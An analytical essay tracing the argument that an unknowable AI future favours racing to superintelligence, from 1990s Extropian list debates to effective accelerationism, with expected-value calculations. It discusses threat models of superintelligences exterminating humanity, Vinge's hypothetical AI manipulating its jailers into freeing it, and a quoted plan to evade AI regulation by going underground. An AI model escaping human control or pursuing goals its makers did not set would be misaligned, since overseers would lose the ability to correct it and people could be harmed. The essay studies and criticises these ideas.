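# The argument that an unknowable future favours speed: from the Extropians list to effective accelerationism

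## What is the argument, and what does it need besides ignorance?

Every version of the speed argument starts from the claim that nobody can know how the arrival of machine intelligence well beyond human ability will turn out, and concludes that we should bring it forward. Eliezer Yudkowsky advertised an essay on the "utter incomprehensibility of beings smarter than human" in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), a message to a mailing list of transhumanists (people who hope to use technology to outgrow the limits of human bodies and minds). The essay's advice was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), called for "radical agnosticism" about where AI leads and concluded that "we should take the plunge", though he also supports work on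 making AI safe.

Yudkowsky has since abandoned the conclusion. He and Nate Soares now want a global ban on advanced AI, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Others have adopted the conclusion, often without knowing its history.

Many people want AI quickly for reasons unrelated to the speed argument. Someone who wants superhuman machines soon because they expect them to be safe and useful is relying on a forecast. Bostrom favours moving fairly quickly under many assumptions, but he reaches that view by assigning probabilities to disaster and calculating from them. The speed argument is stranger because its supporters draw advice about timing from the absence of a forecast.

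### What the choice is about

The transition, whose date is in dispute, is the arrival of machine intelligence well beyond human ability, together with the changes that follow directly from it. The older transhumanist word for it is "singularity". In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) used that word for a change that he thought was comparable to the rise of human life on Earth and would be caused by the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence.

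Acceleration means acting to make the transition come earlier, or opposing measures that would make it come later. An engineer who designs a faster AI chip to bring the transition forward is accelerating, and so is a lobbyist who fights a moratorium, even if the lobbyist is content with the present pace. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that favours the fastest possible growth of technology and intelligence. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, introduced it in a tweet in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*.

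At worst, a badly timed transition could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) explains why timing might affect the odds of such a catastrophe. Delay gives people longer to work on the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue what its makers intend. The resulting rise in the chance of a good transition is the preparation gain. But delay also leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers that a superintelligence might have reduced, particularly engineered organisms and molecular nanotechnology. The background risk is the chance of catastrophe during the delay from these and other non-AI causes, including war. McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other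 risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

Bostrom illustrates the same choice with a patient who has severe heart disease and is considering a dangerous operation. A more skilful surgeon may be available next year, but the patient may die before then.

McAleese and Bostrom reach these conclusions by ranking the dangers, or by putting numbers on them and working out what follows. The speed argument starts from the premise that nobody can do either.

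### Risk, deep uncertainty and expected value

When a person does have probabilities, the usual way to choose is by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 60% chance of gaining 100 points and a 40% chance of losing 50 has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 points, so it is a better choice than 30 points for certain. If the chance of winning drops to 50%, the gamble is worth only 25 points, and the certain 30 is better. The two options are equal when the chance of winning is a little over 53%. Philosophers and economists mostly state the rule in terms of utility, a number for how much the chooser values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the rule as a slogan: "choose the act with the highest expected utility."

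The rule needs probabilities, and the economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), drew the classic distinction between situations where they are available and situations where they are not. In a case of risk, people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with house fires. In a case of uncertainty they don't, generally because the situation is so nearly unique that there is no such group. An insurer can pool ten thousand houses and predict the year's fires quite well, but there is no large group of similar transitions to pool in the same way.

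Knight held that when someone faces a single case purely on its own merits, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty can be measured, because people form an opinion of the odds anyway and act on it much as they would on calculated odds. He thought few real decisions were isolated in this way, since most belong to a long run of similar ones in which errors partly cancel. The exception he allowed was a decision that puts a person's whole fortune, or life, at stake. The transition looks like that exception for the whole species. So anyone who uses Knight's distinction to argue that the transition is beyond probabilities, and that different rules therefore apply, is going further than he did.

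Policy analysts now speak of deep uncertainty. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, defines this as a situation in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the results. The transition meets all three conditions. For the speed argument, it is enough to define deep uncertainty as a state in which one cannot justify a single probability for each outcome, or cannot even list the outcomes.

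Decision theorists usually work with a tidier version, ambiguity, in which a range or set of probabilities fits the evidence. Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of winning the earlier gamble is between 40% and 70%. Its expected value is then between 10 and 55 points. The certain 30 points fall within that range, so expected value alone can't determine which option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022) counts imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the standard theory, and theorists have proposed several rules for such cases.

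### The bare argument

Without any supporting material, the speed argument goes like this:

1. The transition might turn out very well, very badly, or in some way that nobody has imagined.
2. Nobody can justify probabilities for these outcomes.
3. So nobody can show that the transition will be bad.
4. So the transition should come sooner.

Many people dispute step 2. If we accept it, step 3 follows, at least when "show" means giving good reason to think a bad outcome likely. But by the same reasoning, nobody can show that the transition will be good, and step 4 doesn't follow from either statement.

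There are two gaps between steps 3 and 4. One is the leap from "nobody can show it will be bad" to "it will be all right". The blogger Scott Alexander called this the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, his reply to Cowen on Astral Codex Ten. His example is an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Having no idea what it was going to do would not reassure anyone.

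The other gap gets less attention and would remain even if someone closed the one Alexander describes. Steps 1 to 3 are about how the transition will go, but step 4 compares two dates for it. A patient can be confident that an operation this month would succeed and still do better to have it next year.

A little algebra makes the point sharper. Give a good outcome the value 1 and a catastrophe from any cause the value 0, and ignore for now whatever people gain or lose during the wait. Let *p* be the chance that the transition goes well if it comes now, *g* the preparation gain from some period of delay, and *b* the background risk over the same period. Going now is worth *p*. Waiting is worth (1 − *b*)(*p* + *g*), because humanity has to survive the wait and then get through the transition. Speed is the better choice when

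*p* > (1 − *b*)(*p* + *g*), or equivalently *b* > *g* / (*p* + *g*).

The speed argument begins from ignorance about *p*, but knowing *p* alone would not settle whether to hurry. Suppose *p* is exactly one half. If delay would raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, speed is the better choice only when the background risk exceeds about 17%. If delay would raise it by one point, a background risk of 2% is enough. Someone who doesn't know *p*, the gain from delay or the background risk cannot say whether speed or delay is better, and knowing only *p* helps little.

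Alexander suggests that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. If we do that for the statement "the transition would go better sooner than later", and treat the possible gain and loss as equally large because nobody has grounds for thinking otherwise, an earlier transition and a later one are tied.

Philosophers call this position cluelessness, which means having no reasonable basis for saying which of two acts has the better consequences overall. Steps 1 to 3 establish only this, and it supports delay no more than it supports speed. An exchange on the transhumanist lists in March 1999 shows how easily the same ignorance can be used on either side. A contributor signing as den Otter argued that any superhuman mind other than one's own was an unacceptable threat "because it is completely unpredictable", and that a rational person would do almost anything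 to put off the Singularity until he could become such a mind himself. Yudkowsky (1999), who wanted to build one as fast as possible, replied in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* that delay made a devastating war much more likely. He did not claim that superhuman minds were predictable. Den Otter relied on an extra premise too, that nobody should accept being at the mercy of something unpredictable.

RAND's analysts draw a different conclusion from deep uncertainty. They look for policies that work tolerably well across many possible futures and that people can revise as information comes in. Such policies appeal partly because of option value, the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open when more may be learned. But option value does not automatically favour delay, because whether waiting keeps more options open than going ahead is an empirical question.

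### Five premises that would close the gap

An added premise has to imply that sooner is better than later, and it has to be something a person could reasonably believe along with step 2. Both requirements are hard to meet together, because most reasons for preferring one date to another involve some prediction about what happens on or before that date. Writers who reach step 4 have relied on five such premises, often several at once. The following sections test each premise separately, because the failure of one doesn't refute the others.

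*A superintelligence would discover what is valuable.* Here the ignorance extends to values. If people do not know what is worth pursuing, they have reason to build a mind far better than theirs at finding out, whatever the answer turns out to be. Yudkowsky therefore called getting to the Singularity the "Interim Meaning Of Life", a goal to hold until something smarter could supply the real meaning.

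*Waiting is itself dangerous.* This premise is about background risk, and it assumes nothing about what a superintelligence would do except that there is some chance it turns out well. Den Otter (2000), arguing against Yudkowsky in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, quotes his statement of it: AI may well wipe people out, but they must face that chance eventually, and the sooner they do, the less time there is for something else to kill them.

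*Free competition finds good outcomes that planners cannot foresee.* This is e/acc's contribution to the argument. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) argue that regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly observe, so varied, competitive markets will find useful things that "top-down optimal control" would miss. They ask for "faith in the dynamical adaptation process". On this view, the future's unpredictability is a reason to stop trying to direct it.

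*The transition is coming anyway.* Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, asked why anyone would put off a choice between Singularity and extinction that some generation must face. The fullest recent version is by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, an essay on the website of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate entire jobs. They compare civilisation to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way, and argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the technology or wait for others to build it. In Cowen's looser version, the long calm that Americans have lived through is ending whatever they decide about AI.

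*Near-term benefits are the only ones anyone can count.* People can make some estimate of what new medicines and higher incomes would do for those now alive, but not of the effects of an earlier or later transition over millions of years. If the effects that nobody can estimate are left out, the decision depends on the nearer ones, which supporters of acceleration expect to be very large. Barnett and colleagues mention cures that could dramatically extend billions of lives. Bostrom also counts only people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die each day, but he presents this as one moral perspective among several and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. The speed argument needs a stronger premise, one that justifies leaving the far future out of the decision altogether.

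## How did the argument begin on transhumanist mailing lists?

The idea that nobody can see past the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is older than the advice to hurry towards it. Vinge, the idea's best-known early advocate, did not give that advice. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create such intelligence within thirty years, and added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

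### Vinge's wall

Vinge argued that prediction would fail because progress would speed up. Animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection allows. Humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments even faster would take over the work of progress, including building still smarter minds at shorter and shorter intervals. At that point, Vinge thought, people would have to throw away their existing models of the world. Science-fiction writers had already run into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate carefully.

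For Vinge, faster thinking alone would not make the future unknowable. He used "weakly superhuman" for a human-like mind on much faster hardware, and he was willing to predict what one would do. If it thought a million times faster than its jailers, it would eventually give them helpful advice that also set it free. Strong superhumanity was supposed to differ in kind. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life as a very fast dog would produce any human insight. If not, then perhaps no amount of human thought would let us understand minds as far above ours. This is an argument from analogy, and Vinge admitted that analogies were all he had for picturing the first months after the Singularity.

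He didn't think the future was completely unknowable either. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at variable bandwidths and to copy and merge parts of themselves. He thought things could get "pretty bad": humans might go extinct, or human-equivalent minds might be kept as components in larger machines.

Vinge thought that no one could prevent the Singularity if it was technically possible. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage that a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He expected the same competition to defeat attempts to build strict rules into the machines, since the restricted versions would be less capable. But he also thought that people had "the freedom to establish initial conditions", much as a small push decides how an avalanche starts. He conceded that it might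 not be clear which push was the right one.

Vinge looked into intelligence amplification, which means making humans smarter through better interfaces and networks instead of building a separate artificial mind. He had hoped to show that this route was safer but concluded that he couldn't, because enhanced humans would carry millions of years of evolved aggression with them and a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder. He believed the Singularity was both unpredictable and inevitable, and this led him to search for better starting conditions. He wrote that he would sometimes be more comfortable if these events were a thousand years away instead of twenty.

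### The Extropians

The people who argued most about Vinge's idea in the 1990s were on the Extropy Institute's e-mail list, which began in 1991. In a message to the list, *Extropy Institute information*, the institute's president, the philosopher Max More (1997), wrote that it encouraged technologies that would extend life, augment intelligence and get people off the planet, and that it wanted free markets and voluntary associations to take over the useful functions of government. The Observer (1995) found programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians among the members. The Extropians took their name from "extropy", a word coined to mean the opposite of entropy.

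The Extropians' official statement of outlook was mixed on how fast to go. More (1998), in *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, endorsed "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies" and, two sentences later, "surging ahead". He contrasted surging ahead only with stagnation and a return to primitivism, so the passage gives little guidance on whether to take a dangerous step this decade or the next.

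Two other parts of the statement fit badly with the speed argument. More wrote that no mysteries were sacrosanct and that the unknown would yield to an ingenious mind, which is close to the opposite of Vinge's wall. He also contrasted practical optimism with faith, by which he meant confidence that some external force will solve our problems. A plan to build an incomprehensible mind and let it solve them looks a lot like the faith he warned against.

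The list had no official position on the question. When it split in two in May 1998, More kept one half open to everyone, including anti-Extropians, and reserved the other for members who didn't want to keep debating the basics (More, 1998, *META*).

### The earliest date or the best odds?

Yudkowsky came to the subject when he read a sentence of Vinge's about extrapolation breaking down, in a library copy of a story collection. He decided on the spot how he would spend the rest of his life. He announced "Staring Into The Singularity" to the Extropians list on 18 November 1996. In the announcement, he mentioned the "utter incomprehensibility" of greater minds, promised to explain why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity, and advised readers to hurry.

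Within three days, Tim Freeman, who had followed the link but didn't regularly read the list, wrote privately to Yudkowsky with an objection. Yudkowsky (1996) forwarded the whole exchange to the Extropians in *Interim purpose*. Freeman agreed that the Singularity was the goal, but said people should try to reach it with as high a probability as possible. He argued that any suffering in the meantime would be tiny compared with what everyone would lose if the Singularity never came, so there was no reason to accept worse odds for an earlier date.

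He also thought the wait might be long. In his view, nobody knew how to build a stable society of enhanced people, or even one stable enhanced person, and there was a good chance that nothing would happen by 2035. He thought it prudent to stay alive through calorie restriction, the best life-extension method he knew of, or, failing that, to be frozen for later revival. But he allowed that speed and safety might overlap. He recalled a remark by the theorist Eric Drexler that the sooner people start on nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom), the more slowly it will arrive. If people start early, their supporting tools are still primitive, so they have longer to plan between first taking the technology seriously and facing its consequences.

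Yudkowsky rejected nearly all of this. He replied that if the Singularity hadn't happened by 2035, it never would. He saw the problem as "lack of time", so the fastest path to the Singularity was also the one most likely to reach it. He dismissed Drexler's gradual run-up, saying the whole thing might take 14 hours after the right person walked into a nanotechnology laboratory. He also advised against worrying about the stability of an enhanced society.

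This reply is better than it may look because it accepts Freeman's standard. Both men now wanted the highest probability of arriving at all, and they disagreed about a factual question, how long civilisation would last. They were not estimating how likely the arrival was to go well. Freeman came closest to raising this when he worried that people revived from the freezer might be useful only as pets. Yudkowsky answered that "the Powers", his name for superhuman minds, would be ethical, and that he was more certain of this than of the sun rising tomorrow.

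The argument for speed depends mostly on that certainty. By the earlier inequality, speed is the better choice when the background risk exceeds *g* / (*p* + *g*). If the Powers are certain to be ethical, and if that is enough for the transition to go well, then *p*, the chance of success now, is 1. Preparation can't raise it further, so the preparation gain *g* is 0, and any background risk is a sufficient reason to hurry. If *p* is instead 0.8, and ten years of work would raise it to 0.9, the background risk over those ten years has to exceed about 11% for speed to be the better choice. Yudkowsky may well have thought the risk was higher than that, but without the claim about ethics he would have needed to argue for a figure.

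It also contradicts the ignorance he professed. If greater minds are utterly incomprehensible, then nobody knows whether they will be ethical, let alone with more confidence than people have in the sunrise. Someone might still know that the Powers would do good without knowing what they would do, just as I can be confident that a good doctor will pick a sensible treatment without knowing which one. But I have that confidence because I know something about what doctors want and how they train. Knowing the same about the Powers would make them comprehensible in the respect that matters most for the decision. Yudkowsky even predicted a specific thing they would do. When Freeman said that he feared irrelevance more than evil, Yudkowsky predicted that the Powers would upgrade people, since they could easily spare a tiny fraction of their attention to do it.

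### How incomprehensible is incomprehensible?

Other people on the list challenged the claim that the future was unknowable. Yudkowsky set out the theory behind that claim in a message of 3 December 1996. He argued that a mind's intelligence depends on its basic concepts and on what it can build out of them. He imagined a leap that would turn everything people now have to build up in their heads into basic concepts, so that a mind could take in all of human knowledge at once, as we take in a picture. A human brain could follow the thoughts that such a mind built out of those concepts only by simulating them over billions of years.

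Damien Sullivan, replying to Yudkowsky six days later, thought this undermined Yudkowsky's case. He argued that a dog's mind could run for a billion years without having a human thought. But if humans could simulate a Power at all, however slowly, then humans and Powers belonged in the same category, and dogs did not. Sullivan was relying on the computer science result that a universal machine can carry out any computation another machine can, given enough time and memory. He also asked how Yudkowsky could be ignorant of the meaning of life yet sure that a Power that discovered it would behave ethically.

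I think Sullivan was right about "utter" incomprehensibility, but being able to understand something in a billion years doesn't help someone choose a date for the transition. The more useful question is whether people can understand enough, in the time they have, to tell better prospects from worse ones.

That question came up in September 1998, when list members and several outside writers debated Vinge's idea with him. Hal Finney and the economist Robin Hanson both denied that posthumans had to be beyond our understanding. Hanson criticized the claim that posthumans are to us as we are to goldfish, because it assumes a single ladder of intelligence on which no creature can understand another much higher up. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and some developed sciences of mind. He argued that even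 rather stupid computer programs can handle almost any idea if someone explains it in enough detail, and that groups of people routinely manage systems no single member understands. Hanson granted that the best account of future minds might need concepts nobody had yet invented, but he saw no reason why people couldn't learn or invent them. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually, as it always has, rather than end abruptly.

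Hanson also worried about the effect of the word "unknowable" on the discussion. Vinge's fans were rebuking people for even trying to analyse what would come after the singularity. Hanson pointed out that Vinge himself admitted he liked to think about it.

Bostrom's contribution bears most directly on the speed argument. He noted that radical unpredictability is a very strong claim, since it means we not only lack knowledge of the world after the Singularity but can't get any. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to try to make the Singularity go well, because they couldn't anticipate how their actions would affect it. Bostrom rejected the claim, arguing that people would be building these minds and so should be able to influence their values, from which we could predict a good deal about the outcome. The same reasoning works against haste, because if nothing we do now has a foreseeable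 effect after the Singularity, neither does reaching it sooner. The case for hurrying would then have to rest entirely on what might happen before it.

Yudkowsky defended the wall in the same discussion. He argued that when people imagine life after the Singularity, they carry over assumptions that ultimately rest on evolution, on the large-scale behaviour of matter or on bargaining between limited creatures, and that a superintelligence could remove all of these. He proposed testing an argument about the aftermath by asking whether one could program it into a blank-slate AI that had none of our defaults. This is a sensible warning against picturing superintelligences as clever humans, but a much less persuasive reason to give up on prediction, since an argument can pass the test. Yudkowsky evidently thought that some did. He had called the subject futile in 1996, but *Singularity Analysis*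 (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered a series of "educated guesses" about life after the Singularity.

### Speed whatever the odds

On 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) told the list in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* that he had got large chunks of "Staring" wrong. He was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking humans apart for spare atoms, because simple efficiency might require it.

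The advice didn't weaken along with the forecast. Yudkowsky wrote that the relative probabilities didn't really matter. In his view, either life has meaning or it doesn't, and either we'll be upgraded or we'll die. He said his dedication to the Singularity would be much the same if these probabilities varied anywhere between 0% and 90%.

This is the closest anyone on the list came to a pure argument from ignorance, and its form is respectable. Decision theorists say one act dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. Choosing a dominant act doesn't require probabilities, so if hurrying dominated waiting, ignorance about the transition would be no obstacle.

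Hurrying is the dominant choice only if you have already settled what matters. If human life has value and the Powers dismantle everyone anyway, waiting does better, because people would at least have had more years of life, and perhaps time to prevent it. Yudkowsky denied that this outcome was so terrible. He argued that all earlier generations have died, that humanity will certainly be gone in a billion years, and that it might die giving birth to something greater. Someone who agrees with all that may be indifferent to the odds, but they matter a great deal to anyone who doesn't. Sullivan had objected two years earlier, replying "I care" when Yudkowsky wrote that if our lives had no objective meaning he didn't care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground us up.

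Bostrom took up the underlying claim about ethics with him that December, and Yudkowsky eventually retracted it.

### A deadline

A year later, Yudkowsky's public case no longer claimed certainty. On 12 December 1999 he told the list that the purpose of AI was to create something substantially smarter than humans and to end human history "before it gets ugly", for example through nanotechnological warfare. He said nobody really knew what would come after that, because anyone who knew what the AIs would do would have to be as smart as they were. But he thought it was "probably better" than carrying on with human minds until we blew ourselves up.

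This version is more honest than the one Freeman got. It is also no longer an argument from ignorance, because "probably better" is a comparative forecast about something described as unknown in the previous sentence.

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a book-length web document that Yudkowsky revised over the following year, proposed building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and repeatedly redesigns itself. He wanted it finished by 2010 and preferably by 2005, but said these dates were targets, not predictions. He chose them by estimating when each technology would arrive if nobody intervened. He gave nanotechnology even odds of arriving by around 2010 and a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020. He estimated 2020 for AI and 2040 for uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. He expected nanotechnology to bring a war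 that might kill everyone, so he wanted AI to come first, which meant speeding it up by about a decade. He thought uploading was too far off to be worth trying to develop before nanotechnology.

He proposed to do this through an open-source project, a commercial AI industry to share the costs, and a nonprofit Singularity Institute, which was founded in July 2000. He also wanted supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI development, or to evade any rules that passed by moving the project to Australia or China and, if necessary, going underground. But he was selective about what to speed up, hoping to bring forward uses of AI that would steady the economy, such as education, and to avoid those that would cause mass unemployment.

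An appendix sets out the decision theory, which is ordinary expected value. Yudkowsky imagined one act with a 30% chance of leading to nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, and another with chances of 20% and 45%. He left the example unfinished. If the Singularity counts as +1, war as −*L* and everything else as 0, the acts are worth 0.5 − 0.3*L* and 0.45 − 0.2*L*, so the second is better whenever *L* is more than one half. Accepting a slightly lower chance of the Singularity in return for less risk of war is therefore worthwhile, unless you think the war would be less than half as bad as the Singularity would be good.

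The +1 is awkward because the method required Yudkowsky to put a value on the Singularity, which his ignorance was supposed to rule out. He treated every kind of Singularity as a single outcome and said that people were in no position to be "picky, at all" about which kind they got. But if half of all Singularities would be as bad as the others are good, the +1 becomes 0, and only the risk of war is left to compare.

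He also admitted how little he knew about the danger he was racing against. He found it hard to picture exactly how the descent into chaos would happen, and he couldn't find any account of the stages nanotechnology would go through or work out how governments would react. He expected the worst because he thought nuclear weapons have built-in limits that make war less likely, and nanoweapons would lack them. Still, he was deeply uncertain about both technologies, and he treated his uncertainty about nanotechnology as grounds for alarm while accepting his uncertainty about the other technology.

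## Does not knowing what is valuable favour building a mind that could find out?

A year before *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky thought he could show that building a superintelligence was right without assuming anything about what is right. On 2 December 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians list that his commitment to the Singularity came from "a tight logic chain of minimal length". He wanted to rely on logic because he distrusted the goals people are born with, which he saw as left over from hunter-gatherer tribes. He compared choosing a wrong goal to having a hallucination, and wanted "the real answers, not evolution's trick questions". When someone asked to see the chain, he posted it the next day.

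### The Singularity logic

Slightly condensed, it runs:

1. Begin with no goals at all.
2. Either no goal has any value or at least one does. If none does, every choice is worth zero, so this possibility can't affect which choice is best. We can therefore act as if something has value, however unlikely that is.
3. A superintelligence is the best means of finding out what has value, and it will try to act on what it finds.
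4. So building a superintelligence has positive value.

Yudkowsky said step 2 proved only that we can act as if something has value. He was less careful about step 3, calling its two claims very probable but too complex to justify in the message.

Yudkowsky's steps rested on two assumptions, which he labelled LA1 and RA1. LA1 is that moral questions have real answers, the same for every observer and independent of anyone's opinion. He defended it by saying that if it were false, he could do whatever he wanted without being truly wrong, and he wanted to behave as if it were true. RA1 is the premise of ignorance: "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you." The following month he said that he hadn't a clue what the objective morality was, and that if he had, he wouldn't be building superintelligences to "clue me in".

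Yudkowsky thought the same logic would work on a machine. In February 1999 he wrote out step 2 in notation for an AI with a blank goal system, and argued that such an AI would arrive at goals of its own whatever its programmers had put in. The argument that convinced him to build the machine was therefore also his reason for thinking it would search for what is right. Yudkowsky (1999) brought the idea to a wider audience in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, telling readers that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors".

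### What cancels and what doesn't

Ten years later, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* to attack it. He worked from memory because he found his old writing too painful to read, but the main steps match the posts. His reconstruction also includes a reply to critics. According to this reply, anyone who says that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity must mean either that this would be the right thing to do, or that nothing is right, in which case building the machine isn't wrong either.

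The cancellation in step 2 is valid. Let *u* be the probability that something matters. The expected value of building the machine, minus that of not building it, is

*u* × (the difference if something matters) + (1 − *u*) × 0.

Whether this is positive depends only on the difference if something matters, and the answer is the same whether *u* is 90% or 1%. Yudkowsky noticed in 2008 that the same reasoning works just as well if every outcome has a utility of 100. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, and only comparisons between outcomes affect a choice. So we can ignore any state of the world in which all our acts are equally good, whether because nothing has value or because everything has the same value.

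The problem lies in the remaining states. The table below uses illustrative numbers to compare building the machine now with preparing first. As before, a good outcome is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0. Preparation carries a 10% background risk, and if the machine would otherwise lack the right motives, preparation has an even chance of providing them.

| State of the world | Build now | Prepare, then build |
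|---|---|---|
| All outcomes are equally good | 0 | 0 |
| Something matters, and any superintelligence acts on what it learns | 1 | 0.9 |
| Something matters, but a superintelligence acts on it only if its makers gave it that motive | 0 | 0.45 |
| Human survival is what matters, and a superintelligence spares people only if its makers saw to it | 0 | 0.45 |

Step 3 can safely ignore the top row, but it also ignores the bottom two, where the acts are not equally good and so do not cancel. Suppose something does matter, and let *q* be the chance that any superintelligence would act on what it learned. Building now is then worth *q*, and preparing first is worth 0.9*q* + 0.45(1 − *q*). Building now is better only if *q* is above about 82%. With a background risk of 30% instead of 10%, the threshold falls to about 54%. The cancellation dealt with the probability that anything matters at all,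 which does not affect either threshold.

The reply to critics fails for the same reason. A superintelligence might know that wiping out humanity was wrong and still do it. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he had thought of "should" as a kind of pure compellingness, which would move any mind that worked it out, and had not noticed that this was an assumption.

### Do we know nothing about morality?

Bostrom, then at the London School of Economics, replied on 4 December 1998 that the argument was interesting but unsound, because RA1 was false. People don't know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, he wrote, but probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and they could easily list many more such truths. If we know some moral truths, it is no longer clear that we should cause a Singularity "no matter what". Perhaps it matters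 that people now alive get the chance to live on afterwards, which would affect when and how hard to push for it. If postponing the Singularity by one year would dramatically increase everyone's chance of survival, Bostrom felt pretty sure that waiting would be right.

Yudkowsky answered within hours. He agreed that his argument would fail if RA1 was wrong, but he didn't accept that RA1 was wrong. He put the probability that torture for fun was "not right" at 90% or more. He thought it possible that pain was morally neutral and the torturer's joy was not, but said he would cheerfully shoot the torturer anyway.

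Bostrom pointed out that his objection didn't depend on certainty and worked just as well with probabilities. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that in that case it no longer contradicted his argument, but it does. RA1 could mean that nobody is certain about morality, or that nobody has any idea about it. The first reading is very plausible but doesn't help him much. Someone who is 90% confident about torture presumably also has a view about killing everyone on Earth, and that view gives weight to the bottom row of the table. Yudkowsky's argument needs the second, much stronger reading, which he doesn't seem to believe, since he is prepared to shoot torturers.

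Yudkowsky later argued against the strong claim himself. In *Could Anything Be Right?*, he asks what "should" could mean to someone who knew nothing about morality, not even how to learn about it. Such a person couldn't tell a superintelligence what to look for, or recognise the answer.

Yudkowsky did have a reasonable worry about relying on what we already believe. When Bostrom said it didn't matter if human morality was an arbitrary product of evolution, Yudkowsky replied that someone 500 years ago could have defended a flat Earth or human sacrifice in the same way. Moral opinion has been badly wrong before. But people who turned against human sacrifice did so partly because they already cared about the victims, and they didn't have to start from a blank slate to see the mistake.

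His answer to the one-year case is more surprising. He said he didn't morally care when the Singularity happened, as long as it was in the next thousand years or so, and that any trade-off between time and probability should favour probability. By that standard, he too would have waited a year if waiting made the Singularity more likely. The logic chain doesn't specify when the Singularity should happen, and he was in a hurry only because he thought humanity might destroy itself first.

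He didn't take into account the chance that people would survive the Singularity. He thought that if saving them was moral, the machines would recognise that for themselves, and if it wasn't, nobody should try to make them do it. If the machines turned out not to care about morality, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out "short of trying it".

This is an odd place to stop. Yudkowsky had named the possibility his argument depends on, admitted that he couldn't rule it out, and proposed to test it with an experiment that might kill everyone. Even if there were no other test, the experiment would be justified only if the odds were good enough, and he hadn't said what they were.

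### Can a mind know what is right and not care?

Bostrom did not think that a superintelligence had to be moral. Yudkowsky (1998) quoted and answered his argument in a message of 6 December. Bostrom wrote that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but may not be motivated to act accordingly. Some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences. Bostrom later gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the general claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

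Wicked geniuses are fairly weak evidence for it, since Yudkowsky could always say that they weren't intelligent enough. He gave a better argument after he changed his mind. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a system with two parts, a model that connects possible actions to their outcomes and a utility function that ranks the outcomes. A better model makes the system better at achieving the highest-ranked outcome, but it doesn't change the ranking. If the system learned that people call some other outcome "right", it would only add that fact to its model. The argument doesn't establish what any particular machine would want, but it does make the third row of the table a real possibility and a *q* of 82% hard to justify by reasoning alone.

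In February 1999 Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences probably wouldn't have goal systems, and that a mind's choices would shift as it became more intelligent. Bostrom replied that intelligent behaviour means purposeful action, so an intelligent agent must be trying to achieve some outcome. He also held that deliberation can't change our most fundamental values, because we would have to judge the change by values more fundamental still. Yudkowsky objected that people switch fundamental values every time they change religion.

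He was probably right that values can shift as a mind learns. But his argument works only if they shift towards the truth, and religious conversion is poor evidence for that, since people convert both to and from the same religions.

His best point about Bostrom's remedy was that the programmers might get the moral drives wrong. He asked Bostrom to define "human", and imagined a machine with too rigid a definition keeping people alive for "googolplexes of years", endlessly screaming and forbidden to upload themselves or even to relieve their boredom. He argued that errors in the initial values would either cancel out or build up, and he preferred to program the AI "to seek out *correct* answers, not a particular set of answers". He gave only a 1% chance that coercing an AI could bring about paradise where the alternative was extermination.

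This worry has held up much better than the logic chain, and it is still a large part of the alignment problem. But it isn't enough to justify the blank slate, because someone still has to design a machine that seeks correct answers, and errors in that design can build up too.

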